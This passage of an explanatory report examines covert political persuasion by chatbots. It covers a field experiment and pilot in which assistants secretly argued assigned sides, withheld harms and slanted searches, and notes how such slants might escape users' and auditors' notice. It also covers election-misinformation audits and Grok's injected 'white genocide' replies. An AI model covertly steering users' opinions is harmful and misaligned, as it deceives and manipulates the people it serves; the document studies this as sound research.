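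In early tests on real opening messages, the favourable version of the assistant raised UBI in 8 of 40 conversations and the critical version in only 2 of 40. The team used an automated tool to revise the wording of both versions until the rates were 30% and 23%. The imbalance partly returned in live use. After a week, 29% of the people assigned the favourable version had come across the subject, compared with 16% of those assigned the critical one. In September, the researchers gave all three groups a daily lead story and suggested conversation starters, chosen partly to create openings for the subject.

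### Eight weeks against one conversation

The researchers published their main analysis plan before collecting outcome data, which limited their freedom to pick a favorable result afterwards. Analyses they devised later are called post hoc and count as weaker evidence.

The main measure combined three questions about UBI, one of which asked about payments of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people towards the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069. One open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), roughly ten times as far. When answers to a single item were converted to yes or no, the effects were about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The plan had not specified how to do this conversion,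 so these two figures are post hoc.

Velez and colleagues call the hidden effect statistically significant. They had planned a one-sided test, which looks for movement only in the predicted direction, and it gave a p-value of 0.025. If hidden persuasion had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large about 2.5% of the time. A two-sided test, which also allows for people moving away from the assistant's side, would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that hidden persuasion had any effect, but it is much stronger evidence that any effect was small, because even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

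Weak models don't explain the gap. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, one open conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with an unrelated conversation. Only 28% of participants in the field experiment ever switched to Claude, but DeepSeek was clearly persuasive over a full conversation.

### Many people never met the argument

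The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned. When the assistant did mention UBI, it sometimes hedged, and only 44% of the group had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side.

The assistant also mentioned UBI in only 11% of the conversations in which the user had written something that could have led the assistant to raise it. A classifier identified these conversations in a post hoc analysis, and there were about 18 per person over the eight weeks.

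People who met the argument may have differed from those who didn't, so the researchers estimated its effect on them from the randomised groups instead of comparing the two directly. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share who met the argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only those people, their movement must account for the whole group's average:

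0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. It is a complier average causal effect, which means the average effect on "compliers", the people who encountered the argument because of the group they were in. This analysis was in the original plan.

The calculation relies on two assumptions besides random assignment:

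1. **The hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side.** This "exclusion restriction" would fail if hedged mentions also moved people towards the assigned side. The calculation would then credit their movement to the people who met a full argument, and 0.068 would be too high.
2. **Nobody would have met the argument in a comparison group but missed it in the hidden-persuasion group.** This is called monotonicity. It is plausible here, because fewer than 1% of people in the comparison groups ever met the argument.

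By this estimate, about half of the people never encountered the argument, which accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Those who did encounter it still moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation, so limited exposure explains only part of the gap.

### A few sentences, weeks apart

The hidden arguments were short. In conversations where the assistant raised UBI, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This post hoc count probably understates the difference, because a chatbot openly discussing UBI can argue at length without naming it. People who encountered the hidden argument did so in an average of 2.7 conversations, so over eight weeks they would have read roughly 150 words about UBI, scattered among answers to other questions.

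Those words may also have worn off by the time of the survey. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while a person in the hidden-persuasion group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. A post hoc analysis looked at people who had written something that could have prompted a mention of UBI shortly before they took the final survey:

| Last opening before the survey | People | Effect of hidden persuasion (SD) | Approximate 95% interval |
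|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 289 | 0.122 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| All respondents | 2,566 | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The rows overlap, since anyone with an opening on the same day also had one within the week. Among people with an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect for those who encountered the argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures as causal, because people's own use of the assistant determined which subgroups they fell into. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a brief mention had a modest effect that faded within days.

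The tenfold gap therefore partly reflects when the researchers took their measurements. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden effect was small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot's effect on views about immigration fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale over five weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI had faded at the same rate, it would have been about 0.2 SD after five weeks, still six times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

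The researchers also tested whether people who encountered the argument more often changed their opinions more. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction added to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to make the argument. The third of the group with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The extra conversations had no detectable effect on opinion. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message was weak even when people received it.

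This test had little chance of finding a difference, however. The hidden-persuasion group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved 0.034 SD, or about 0.028 SD per conversation. If every conversation added that much, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third:

(1.87 − 0.78) × 0.028 ≈ 0.03

The margin of error for the whole sample was already about that large, and it was wider for a comparison between thirds. The results don't show whether repeated exposure adds up slowly or does nothing.

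### A larger effect in the social media pilot

A pilot on the same platform had a bigger effect. From 21 to 29 July, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 4,423 enrolled people to one of two versions of the assistant. When the user brought up social media, one version argued that it is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account.

While the instructions were active, people with the one-sided version scored 0.17 SD more favourably towards social media on five questions. This effect appeared after little more than a week and was five times that of the hidden UBI arguments. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to 0.06–0.08 SD over the following weeks. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

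The pilot's instruction was much less restrained. Besides withholding the harms of social media and slanting its web searches, the assistant could argue for as long as the user discussed the subject. The pilot also used a different comparison, a balanced version that told people about the harms, which may have pushed some of them the other way and widened the gap. The pilot was not pre-registered, and it can't show which of these differences mattered. But it is a reason not to treat 0.034 SD as the upper limit of a hidden instruction's effect, especially when users raise the subject themselves.

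The one-sided version also lowered people's agreement that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health. The difference was 0.19 SD during the pilot, and about 0.1 SD remained almost two months later.

### What users noticed

In the final survey, participants rated the assistant on a five-point scale for qualities such as bias. The researchers added these questions to their plan during the experiment and treat the results as exploratory. Compared with the control group, people in the hidden-persuasion group agreed slightly more that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, both differences narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

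These averages don't measure how many people noticed the bias. A rise of 0.13 points could mean that about one person in eight raised their rating by a point, or that fewer people became much more suspicious. Participants were rating the assistant in general, so those who sensed bias may not have connected it with UBI.

The open conversation raised ratings of persuasive intent by 1.55 SD compared with the harmless chat, while hidden persuasion raised them by 0.13 SD. But the open conversation also moved opinion ten times as far. Dividing each effect on opinion by the matching rise in suspicion gives about 0.23 for the open conversation and 0.27 for hidden persuasion. The comparison is rough, because people rated a single chat in one case and weeks of use in the other, and the hidden effect is imprecise. Still, there is little sign that hiding the aim produced more persuasion for the same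 amount of suspicion. In the shopping experiment, concealment similarly lowered both detection and influence.

People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant to a friend (by 0.13 points) or to keep using it (by 0.14 points). Velez and colleagues argue that a company that secretly persuades its users risks losing them. In a related study, DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. People who received the strongest version of that message were 0.20 SD less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

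Participants' actual behaviour in the field experiment gives this argument less support. The hidden-persuasion group trusted the assistant as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid participants for ten conversations a week, so the experiment can't show whether unpaid users would have left.

More forceful persuasion would probably have put off more users. In a post hoc test, the researchers took 437 messages that had led the assistant to mention UBI and generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction. They scored both sets with a model trained to predict user preferences. The original, restrained reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the new reply also mentioned UBI. No person rated these replies, so the scores are only a guide to how users would react.

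### Conditions that could raise or lower the effect

Several features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. Payment kept people talking to the assistant, and the daily stories and conversation starters gave it more chances to persuade them. Few people had strong loyalties on UBI. Voters in a prominent election have usually heard more from both sides, and Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect there. A county bus tax such as Measure 12 would come up naturally in far fewer conversations than UBI does.

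The consent form may also have reduced the effect, because it told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. A warning tested by Orchinik and Rand cut persuasion by about half, but people read it just before an argument, whereas participants in the field experiment had consented weeks earlier. Even if the consent form had also cut persuasion by about half, the effect without it would have been only about 0.07 SD.

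Participants had also used the assistant for only a few weeks, and people may defer more to a chatbot they have relied on for years. Participants moved 0.060 SD if they trusted the assistant before the hidden persuasion began and 0.021 SD if they did not, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The researchers used only the instruction. They did not give the assistant slanted sources or train the models to persuade. In the *Science* experiments, such training increased the effect of open models by about a third. An increase of that size would raise an effect of 0.034 SD to about 0.045 SD.

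A company could also instruct its chatbot to raise a subject more often or argue at greater length. The pilot suggests that this might work better, and the user ratings suggest that more people would notice. Alternatively, the chatbot could lean slightly left or right on every subject, which would create many more chances to persuade users than a single policy does. But it would also alter many more answers, so outside auditors would be more likely to detect the slant. The experiment did not test either approach.

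A one-point shift could still decide a close vote. Suppose 100,000 people vote on Measure 12 and 40,000 of them use the same chatbot. If hidden persuasion moved 1% of those users from no to yes, 400 votes would change sides and the margin would move by 800. The true figure would probably be lower, because the experiment's assistant always argued against the user's existing view, while a chatbot promoting the bus tax would often be talking to people who already supported it.

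## How often people discuss politics with chatbots, and signs of effects outside studies

In the eight-week field experiment, researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant and supplied topics that could lead to the policy it was promoting. In an ordinary election, the effect of hidden persuasion would depend on how many people use chatbots without being paid and how often politics comes up.

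### Politics as a share of conversations

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 US conversations on its consumer app, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates to 21–27 September. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day, 3 November.

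| When | What counted | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Politics or public records as the main subject | about 0.5% |
| 21–27 September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| 21–27 September | Any politics, public policy or social issue | 5.75% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | more than 5% |
| Election Day | Any politics, broadly defined | about 10% |

How common political discussion appears to be depends heavily on the definition. As a main subject, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics in the spring, level with home furnishing. The 5.75% also includes people who were following the news, researching public policy or dealing with government services. An operator wanting to slip in a remark about taxes could use any of those conversations, so the broad figure better measures the opportunity for hidden persuasion.

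Between late September and Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting rose about tenfold. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about a fifth. People therefore consult chatbots about politics most just before they vote, when any effect on their opinions has little time to fade.

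Few people ask Claude how to vote. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of the September sample, or 25 conversations, and EconoTimes describes that figure as the upper end of Anthropic's 95% interval. In the spring data, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. This is little reassurance about hidden influence, because a slanted explanation can also sway a voter. Someone who asks only what Measure 12 would do can still get the one-sided answer, and has less reason to treat it as advice.

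Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Some people also ask about prominent races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson spent hours going through his West Virginia ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, the chatbot listed several positions of the sitting Republican senator, but wrote that her Democratic challenger had published less detail and that it had avoided guessing. This kept the answer accurate but left Johnson knowing more about one candidate than the other, an imbalance that can arise without anyone intending it.

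### From conversations to people

A subject can take up a tiny share of conversations and still reach many people. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week, or 80 in the eight weeks before an election. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections, and those conversations fall at random among users, the chance of having at least one is:

1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 34%

In practice, conversations about a topic cluster among users because one person may start many of them, as a reader of Free Systems pointed out. If everyone who asked about the election did so four times, about 10% of users would account for the same number of conversations. The field experiment had some clustering too. Its assistant raised universal basic income in 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and about six in ten people in that group saw it mentioned. If the mentions had been spread at random across 80 conversations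 per person, about 94% would have seen one.

In February, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that 49% used chatbots, 24% used them daily, and 13% used them for news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In October, Pew asked 5,273 adults about the midterms and found that 8% were using chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Most of that 8% had looked for information about candidates or issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

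Other surveys produced higher figures by asking broader questions. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of registered voters thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Some people who plan to ask a chatbot never do, and some may count search summaries as "AI". Pew's 8% is the best of these figures for deliberate use, although it predates the rush in the final weeks.

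Many more people read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, and 62% of voters in the Caucus AI poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. AI summaries can shift attitudes in experiments, but Caucus AI notes that outsiders don't know how many political searches produce them.

The conversation figures also come from Claude users, who are an unusual group. Only 6% of adults in Pew's survey had ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. In three surveys in March and April, the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that between 3.0% and 4.4% of adults had used Claude in the past week. ChatGPT users may discuss politics more or less often than Claude users do.

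### A rough estimate of reach

Suppose ChatGPT's owner secretly promoted one side of a national vote and moved its users' votes by 1 percentage point, the size of the effect on support for a basic income in the field experiment. If 44% of voters used ChatGPT, the total would move by:

0.44 × 1 = 0.44 points

A side that would have won by 50.4% to 49.6% would narrowly lose. But the interval around the 1-point estimate ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the total could move by −0.7 to 1.6 points. The attempt would backfire slightly at the lower end and could overturn a three-point lead at the upper end, since the margin moves twice as far as the total.

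That range reflects only chance in the experiment. The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- **ChatGPT users vote as often as other people.** They are younger, since 57% of adults under 50 use it and 28% of older adults do. If people aged 50 and over cast 60% of the votes, about 40% of voters would be users, and the estimate would fall to 0.40 points.
- **Everyone who ever uses ChatGPT is as exposed as the paid participants were.** If hidden persuasion affected only people who use a chatbot daily, at most 24% of adults, the shift would be no more than 0.24 points.
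- **Votes move as easily as opinions on a basic income.** Firmer views in a prominent race, and conversations with people who already support the candidate, would both reduce the shift.

The influence might instead work only through people who ask about the election. If they are 8% of voters, they would have to move by an average of 5.5 points to produce the same total:

0.44 ÷ 0.08 = 5.5

In survey experiments, chatbots that argued openly about policies moved people by more than 5.5 points. A chatbot that hides its slant has less room to argue, so a 5.5-point shift would be large in a race between well-known candidates, but it is more plausible for a little-known ballot measure. Both calculations estimate what a chatbot's owner could achieve, and neither is evidence that any owner has tried.

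### The case that little has happened

Felix Simon and Karthik Tadepalli doubt that strong laboratory results have turned into comparable influence in the real world. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but expects AI persuasion, whether used for good or ill, to remain limited for the foreseeable future because it is hard to get people's attention and to change views they already hold.

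The Caucus AI poll supports part of this argument. Undecided voters seem easiest to persuade, but only 9% of those undecided about the congressional elections thought they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans.

Influence outside studies could show up as organised misuse or unexplained changes in public opinion. Anthropic found little misuse in its September sample, where about 0.002% of conversations, or roughly five, broke its election rules. The figure covers only what users asked Claude to do, not any slant in Claude's own answers or propaganda that someone produces with an open model on their own computer.

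Opinion polls are too imprecise to show a shift as small as 0.44 points. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults for its September poll, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.44 points between two polls, each would need about 200,000 respondents:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.0044² ≈ 200,000

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split. Even polls that large couldn't separate the chatbots' effect from the effects of the news or the campaigns.

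The lack of visible influence is therefore better evidence against large effects than against small ones. If ChatGPT had moved its users by ten points, the total would have moved by 4.4, and pollsters would have had a fair chance of noticing. There may also have been little influence to notice because no owner of a popular chatbot tried to swing the vote. The field experiment supports the sceptics more strongly, because its researchers did try, with an existing audience, and the effect was still small.

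### Slow, growing or unmeasured effects

Hidden influence may take years to have an effect. A chatbot that slants its explanations of taxes for a decade could change what people take for granted, and an eight-week study wouldn't detect that. But the effects researchers have followed up so far mostly faded within weeks or months. Slow influence would need frequent repetition, or would have to change beliefs that last longer than policy opinions.

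Growing use is a better-supported reason for caution. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, though Gottfried and colleagues note that the question's wording changed. Caucus AI compares chatbots with the early internet, where the share of voters looking for political information rose from 4% in 1996 to 29% in 2004. If chatbot use grows in the same way, the same effect per user would produce a larger total effect.

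Caucus AI also argues that even a small group of chatbot users could decide a close election. This is true, but a local scandal or heavy rain could also decide a close enough race. The argument shows why a small effect would matter, but not whether chatbots have one. Free Systems makes a similar point about Facebook, whose executives used to stress that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still thought that a small part of such a widely used service could shape elections.

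People who choose to ask a question may also be easier to influence than study participants discussing a topic that researchers assigned. Another reader of Free Systems suggested that voters ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers may change their preferences more. That seems most likely for the judicial races and ballot measures that people ask Claude to help them decide on, where Simon's point about settled views applies least.

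Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces the way a voter already leans, so that the voter leaves "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". A poll of voting intentions would miss this effect because the voter's choice would not change, even if the extra confidence made some people more likely to vote.

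### Data that would separate "no effect" from "no measurement"

AI companies hold most of the data on what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude, each using roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups studied how people work with AI, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. None of them studied political influence. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and the researchers saw only the totals. A badly worded question could lead Claude to miscategorize conversations, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

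Researchers studying political influence would need to know how many users discussed an election and how many conversations they had about it. They would also need a record of the chatbot's answers to check whether those answers were slanted. Without that record, a finding that users' opinions didn't change could mean that users resisted a slant or never encountered one.

Measuring the effect would require a randomised comparison inside a widely used chatbot. A company could, for example, give some consenting users its ordinary model and others a version that independent testers had judged more balanced, then ask both groups how they voted. For an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point difference, each group would need about 39,000 people, compared with the 1,422 in the field experiment's hidden-persuasion group.

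Outside researchers could instead invite a random group of voters to use a chatbot, but many would ignore the invitation and others would have used one anyway. If the invitation changed whether only one person in ten used a chatbot, a 1-point effect would shrink to 0.1 points across the group, and each group would need a hundred times as many people, about 3.9 million. Existing studies are far smaller. A reader of Free Systems thought an experiment by Elliott Ash and co-authors on a chatbot called BallotBot was much too small to detect or rule out effects of interest.

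If each group had 39,000 people and the study found no difference between them, the 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.7 points. If there were also records showing that one group had received slanted answers, this would be good evidence that the slant had not moved users by a point or more. The field experiment's interval is too wide to rule out a shift of that size.

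## Audits: what chatbots in public use get wrong and where they lean

Anyone can ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and score the answers, without access to the company's records. Such an audit can show that a chatbot gives a wrong deadline or treats one party's candidates more kindly. Several groups audited the main chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026, and most of the groups were looking for errors.

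### Wrong answers about how to vote

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe an audit of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Dewey Digital, the firm that ran the audit, had collected 151,872 answers by late October. The questions covered voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races for Congress and governor. Dewey Digital took them word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people type into a search box.

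In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The wrong ballot date for Measure 12 would count in both figures. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Chatbots may make more errors on voting rules because the rules differ by state and change between elections. However, the 13.9% and 5.1% figures may not use exactly the same standard for error.

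The choice of chatbot mattered more than the choice of question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were incorrect or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied an equal share of the answers, the other four would have averaged about 7%:

(7 × 13.9 − 33 − 25 − 10) ÷ 4 ≈ 7

Claude's result seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own testing. The company gave two earlier Claude models more than 600 prompts about the midterms and reported that they searched the web in 92% and 95% of cases. Those figures measure how often the models looked for current information, but a model can search and still repeat what it finds on last year's county page.

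In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, chatbots asked in Spanish about voting gave a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) mentions a separate audit, run with partners at the University of Pennsylvania, in which every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, also compared the two languages in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Its researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions per state, along with five adversarial ones about past controversies or disputed claims.

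If testers counted only false statements, a chatbot that declined every question would have a perfect record, but its users would learn nothing. Incomplete answers raise a similar problem. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) advises voters to treat AI tools as a complement to official information. CyberScoop, reporting on the same tests, notes that the chatbots linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time and sometimes named only the Republican and Democratic candidates when others were on the ballot. Every name in such a list is correct, yet the voter thinks only two people are running. The omission also consistently favours the two large parties, a slant that an error count would miss.

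How testers reach a chatbot can change the result. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described a test of AI models through their developer interfaces, which programmers use to build products. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use Llama 2 that way. Proof News answered that many apps run on those interfaces, so voters may use the models through them without knowing it. Both points are fair, and a score from one route shouldn't be treated as a score for the other.

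### Errors in answers about the news

Chatbots make errors more often when answering questions about current events. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the evaluation company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

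"At least one" makes long answers look worse than short ones. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the rest. An answer with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty claims has a 33% chance:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The 36% and the 13.9% could come from chatbots that are equally accurate on each claim, because answers about a war tend to contain more claims than answers about a ballot deadline.

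Forum AI reported a much higher headline figure, judging that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If every factual error counted as a failure, then about 54% of the answers failed without containing one. More than half of the failures would therefore rest on judgments about slant and sourcing, which are harder to check. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, an anchorchange newsletter by one of Forum AI's own experts, says the tools are "getting it wrong nearly every time", although most of the election answers contained no factual error.

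### Why estimates of Kremlin propaganda differ

The results of audits for foreign propaganda have differed even more. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a network of 167 websites that posed as local American newspapers, such as the "Boston Times". The network belonged to John Mark Dougan, who spread Russian disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false stories 32% of the time.

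Greene and Shapiro (2026) found a much lower rate in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. The two Princeton researchers built a system that automatically generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news reports about Ukraine. They used it to put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses, about three per question from each model. Even when a question came from a narrative the Kremlin was pushing, the answer agreed with that narrative less than 10% of the time. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

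Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Size certainly affected how precise the older figure was. NewsGuard's 570 responses would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if each were independent. But they covered only 19 stories, and a chatbot that falls for a story once will probably fall for it again. If each story counts only once, the margin grows to about 21 points:

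1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 570) ≈ 0.04

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 19) ≈ 0.21

The true rate for stories of that kind could then be anywhere from 11% to 53%. A small sample can make an estimate too high or too low, but the choice of questions can push it specifically upward. Fabricated stories from fake newspapers get little coverage elsewhere, so a chatbot that searches the web may find only the fabrication. Thousands of news reports have rebutted the Kremlin's broad arguments about the war, so a chatbot asked about one of those has plenty of better sources to draw on.

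The wording of questions also affects audit results. Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe* describes an ISD test of 300 questions, some neutral, some biased and some openly manipulative. ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok often cited sources linked to the Russian state. Averaging over all three kinds of question mixes the answers a curious reader would see with those someone could provoke on purpose. Greene and Shapiro avoid this by reporting results for questions drawn from propaganda separately from those for ordinary questions.

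Scoring also moves the number. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives the breakdown of NewsGuard's 570 responses: 152 repeated the false story outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 245 debunked it and 144 were refusals. The same answers support several rates:

| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition with or without a disclaimer, all responses | 181 ÷ 570 | 32% |
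| Outright repetition only, all responses | 152 ÷ 570 | 27% |
| Repetition with or without a disclaimer, refusals left out | 181 ÷ 426 | 42% |

None of these choices brings the figure near 10%. The kind of story probably explains more of the gap than the scoring does, and the models also changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026.

Greene and Shapiro used three measures: whether an answer agreed with a propaganda narrative, whether it gave the Kremlin's view without correcting it, and whether it cited a Kremlin-linked site. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. The best-performing model depended on the measure. ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains.

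Their results are good evidence that the main chatbots seldom repeat Russian war propaganda outright. They are weaker evidence about the influence that Waight and colleagues studied, where state media in the training text made a model's answers more favourable to a government. An answer can be more favourable to a government without repeating a listed narrative or citing a listed site.

### A fake video during early voting

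On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online of a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, and accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. The next day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real man of that name said he was not the man in the video. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that makes fake whistleblower videos.

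Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September, and neither answered NewsGuard's requests for comment.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, attributes the failure to a "data void", a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. In the first hours after a fabrication appears, a chatbot that searches for it finds little else. Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots in particular and thinks it may have benefited by accident. She wants chatbots to flag thinly sourced subjects, as many search engines do.

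This case is compatible with the low rates that Greene and Shapiro found. Suppose a chatbot repeats a new false claim in half of its answers on the first day and in 1% of them over the next 99 days. An audit that spread its questions evenly over the 100 days would report about 1.5%:

(0.50 + 99 × 0.01) ÷ 100 ≈ 1.5%

But most people would ask in the first day or two, when the video is spreading most widely and the chatbot's answers are least accurate. During early voting, some of them would vote before the answers improved.

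A published fact check does not always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims then circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it published its own articles on them. Nobody has reported how many people asked a chatbot about the Talarico video, or whether the answers changed any votes.

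### Grok and South Africa

The best-known case of an instruction from inside the company involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. On 14 May 2025, people on X who asked Grok about baseball or the renaming of a streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that there is an organised effort to exterminate the country's white population. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims.

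xAI said a day later that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of the company's policies. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to tighten its review of changes and to have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

Users noticed within hours because the replies had nothing to do with their questions, and because Grok posts many of its answers in public, where people could compare them. A more careful attempt would have avoided both problems. In the eight-week field experiment, Velez and colleagues told their assistant to raise its subject only where it fitted, in private conversations, and users' ratings of bias barely rose. The Grok episode shows that someone with access can change what a popular chatbot tells people about politics.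 Its quick discovery gives little reason to expect that other attempts would be noticed, since the ones that come to light will tend to be clumsy.

Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders check one place where a slant can enter. They still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and they can't learn anything about post-training from it.

Later tests of Grok produced different results. Stray and colleagues found a mixed lean, and the research that PsyPost described found a conservative one. In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison in which Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models. These tests measured different things, and none could show whether anyone at xAI had chosen the lean they found.

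### How to score a political lean

Anthropic's comparison used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. One of Anthropic's own models judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing, although the company also ran checks with a competitor's model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

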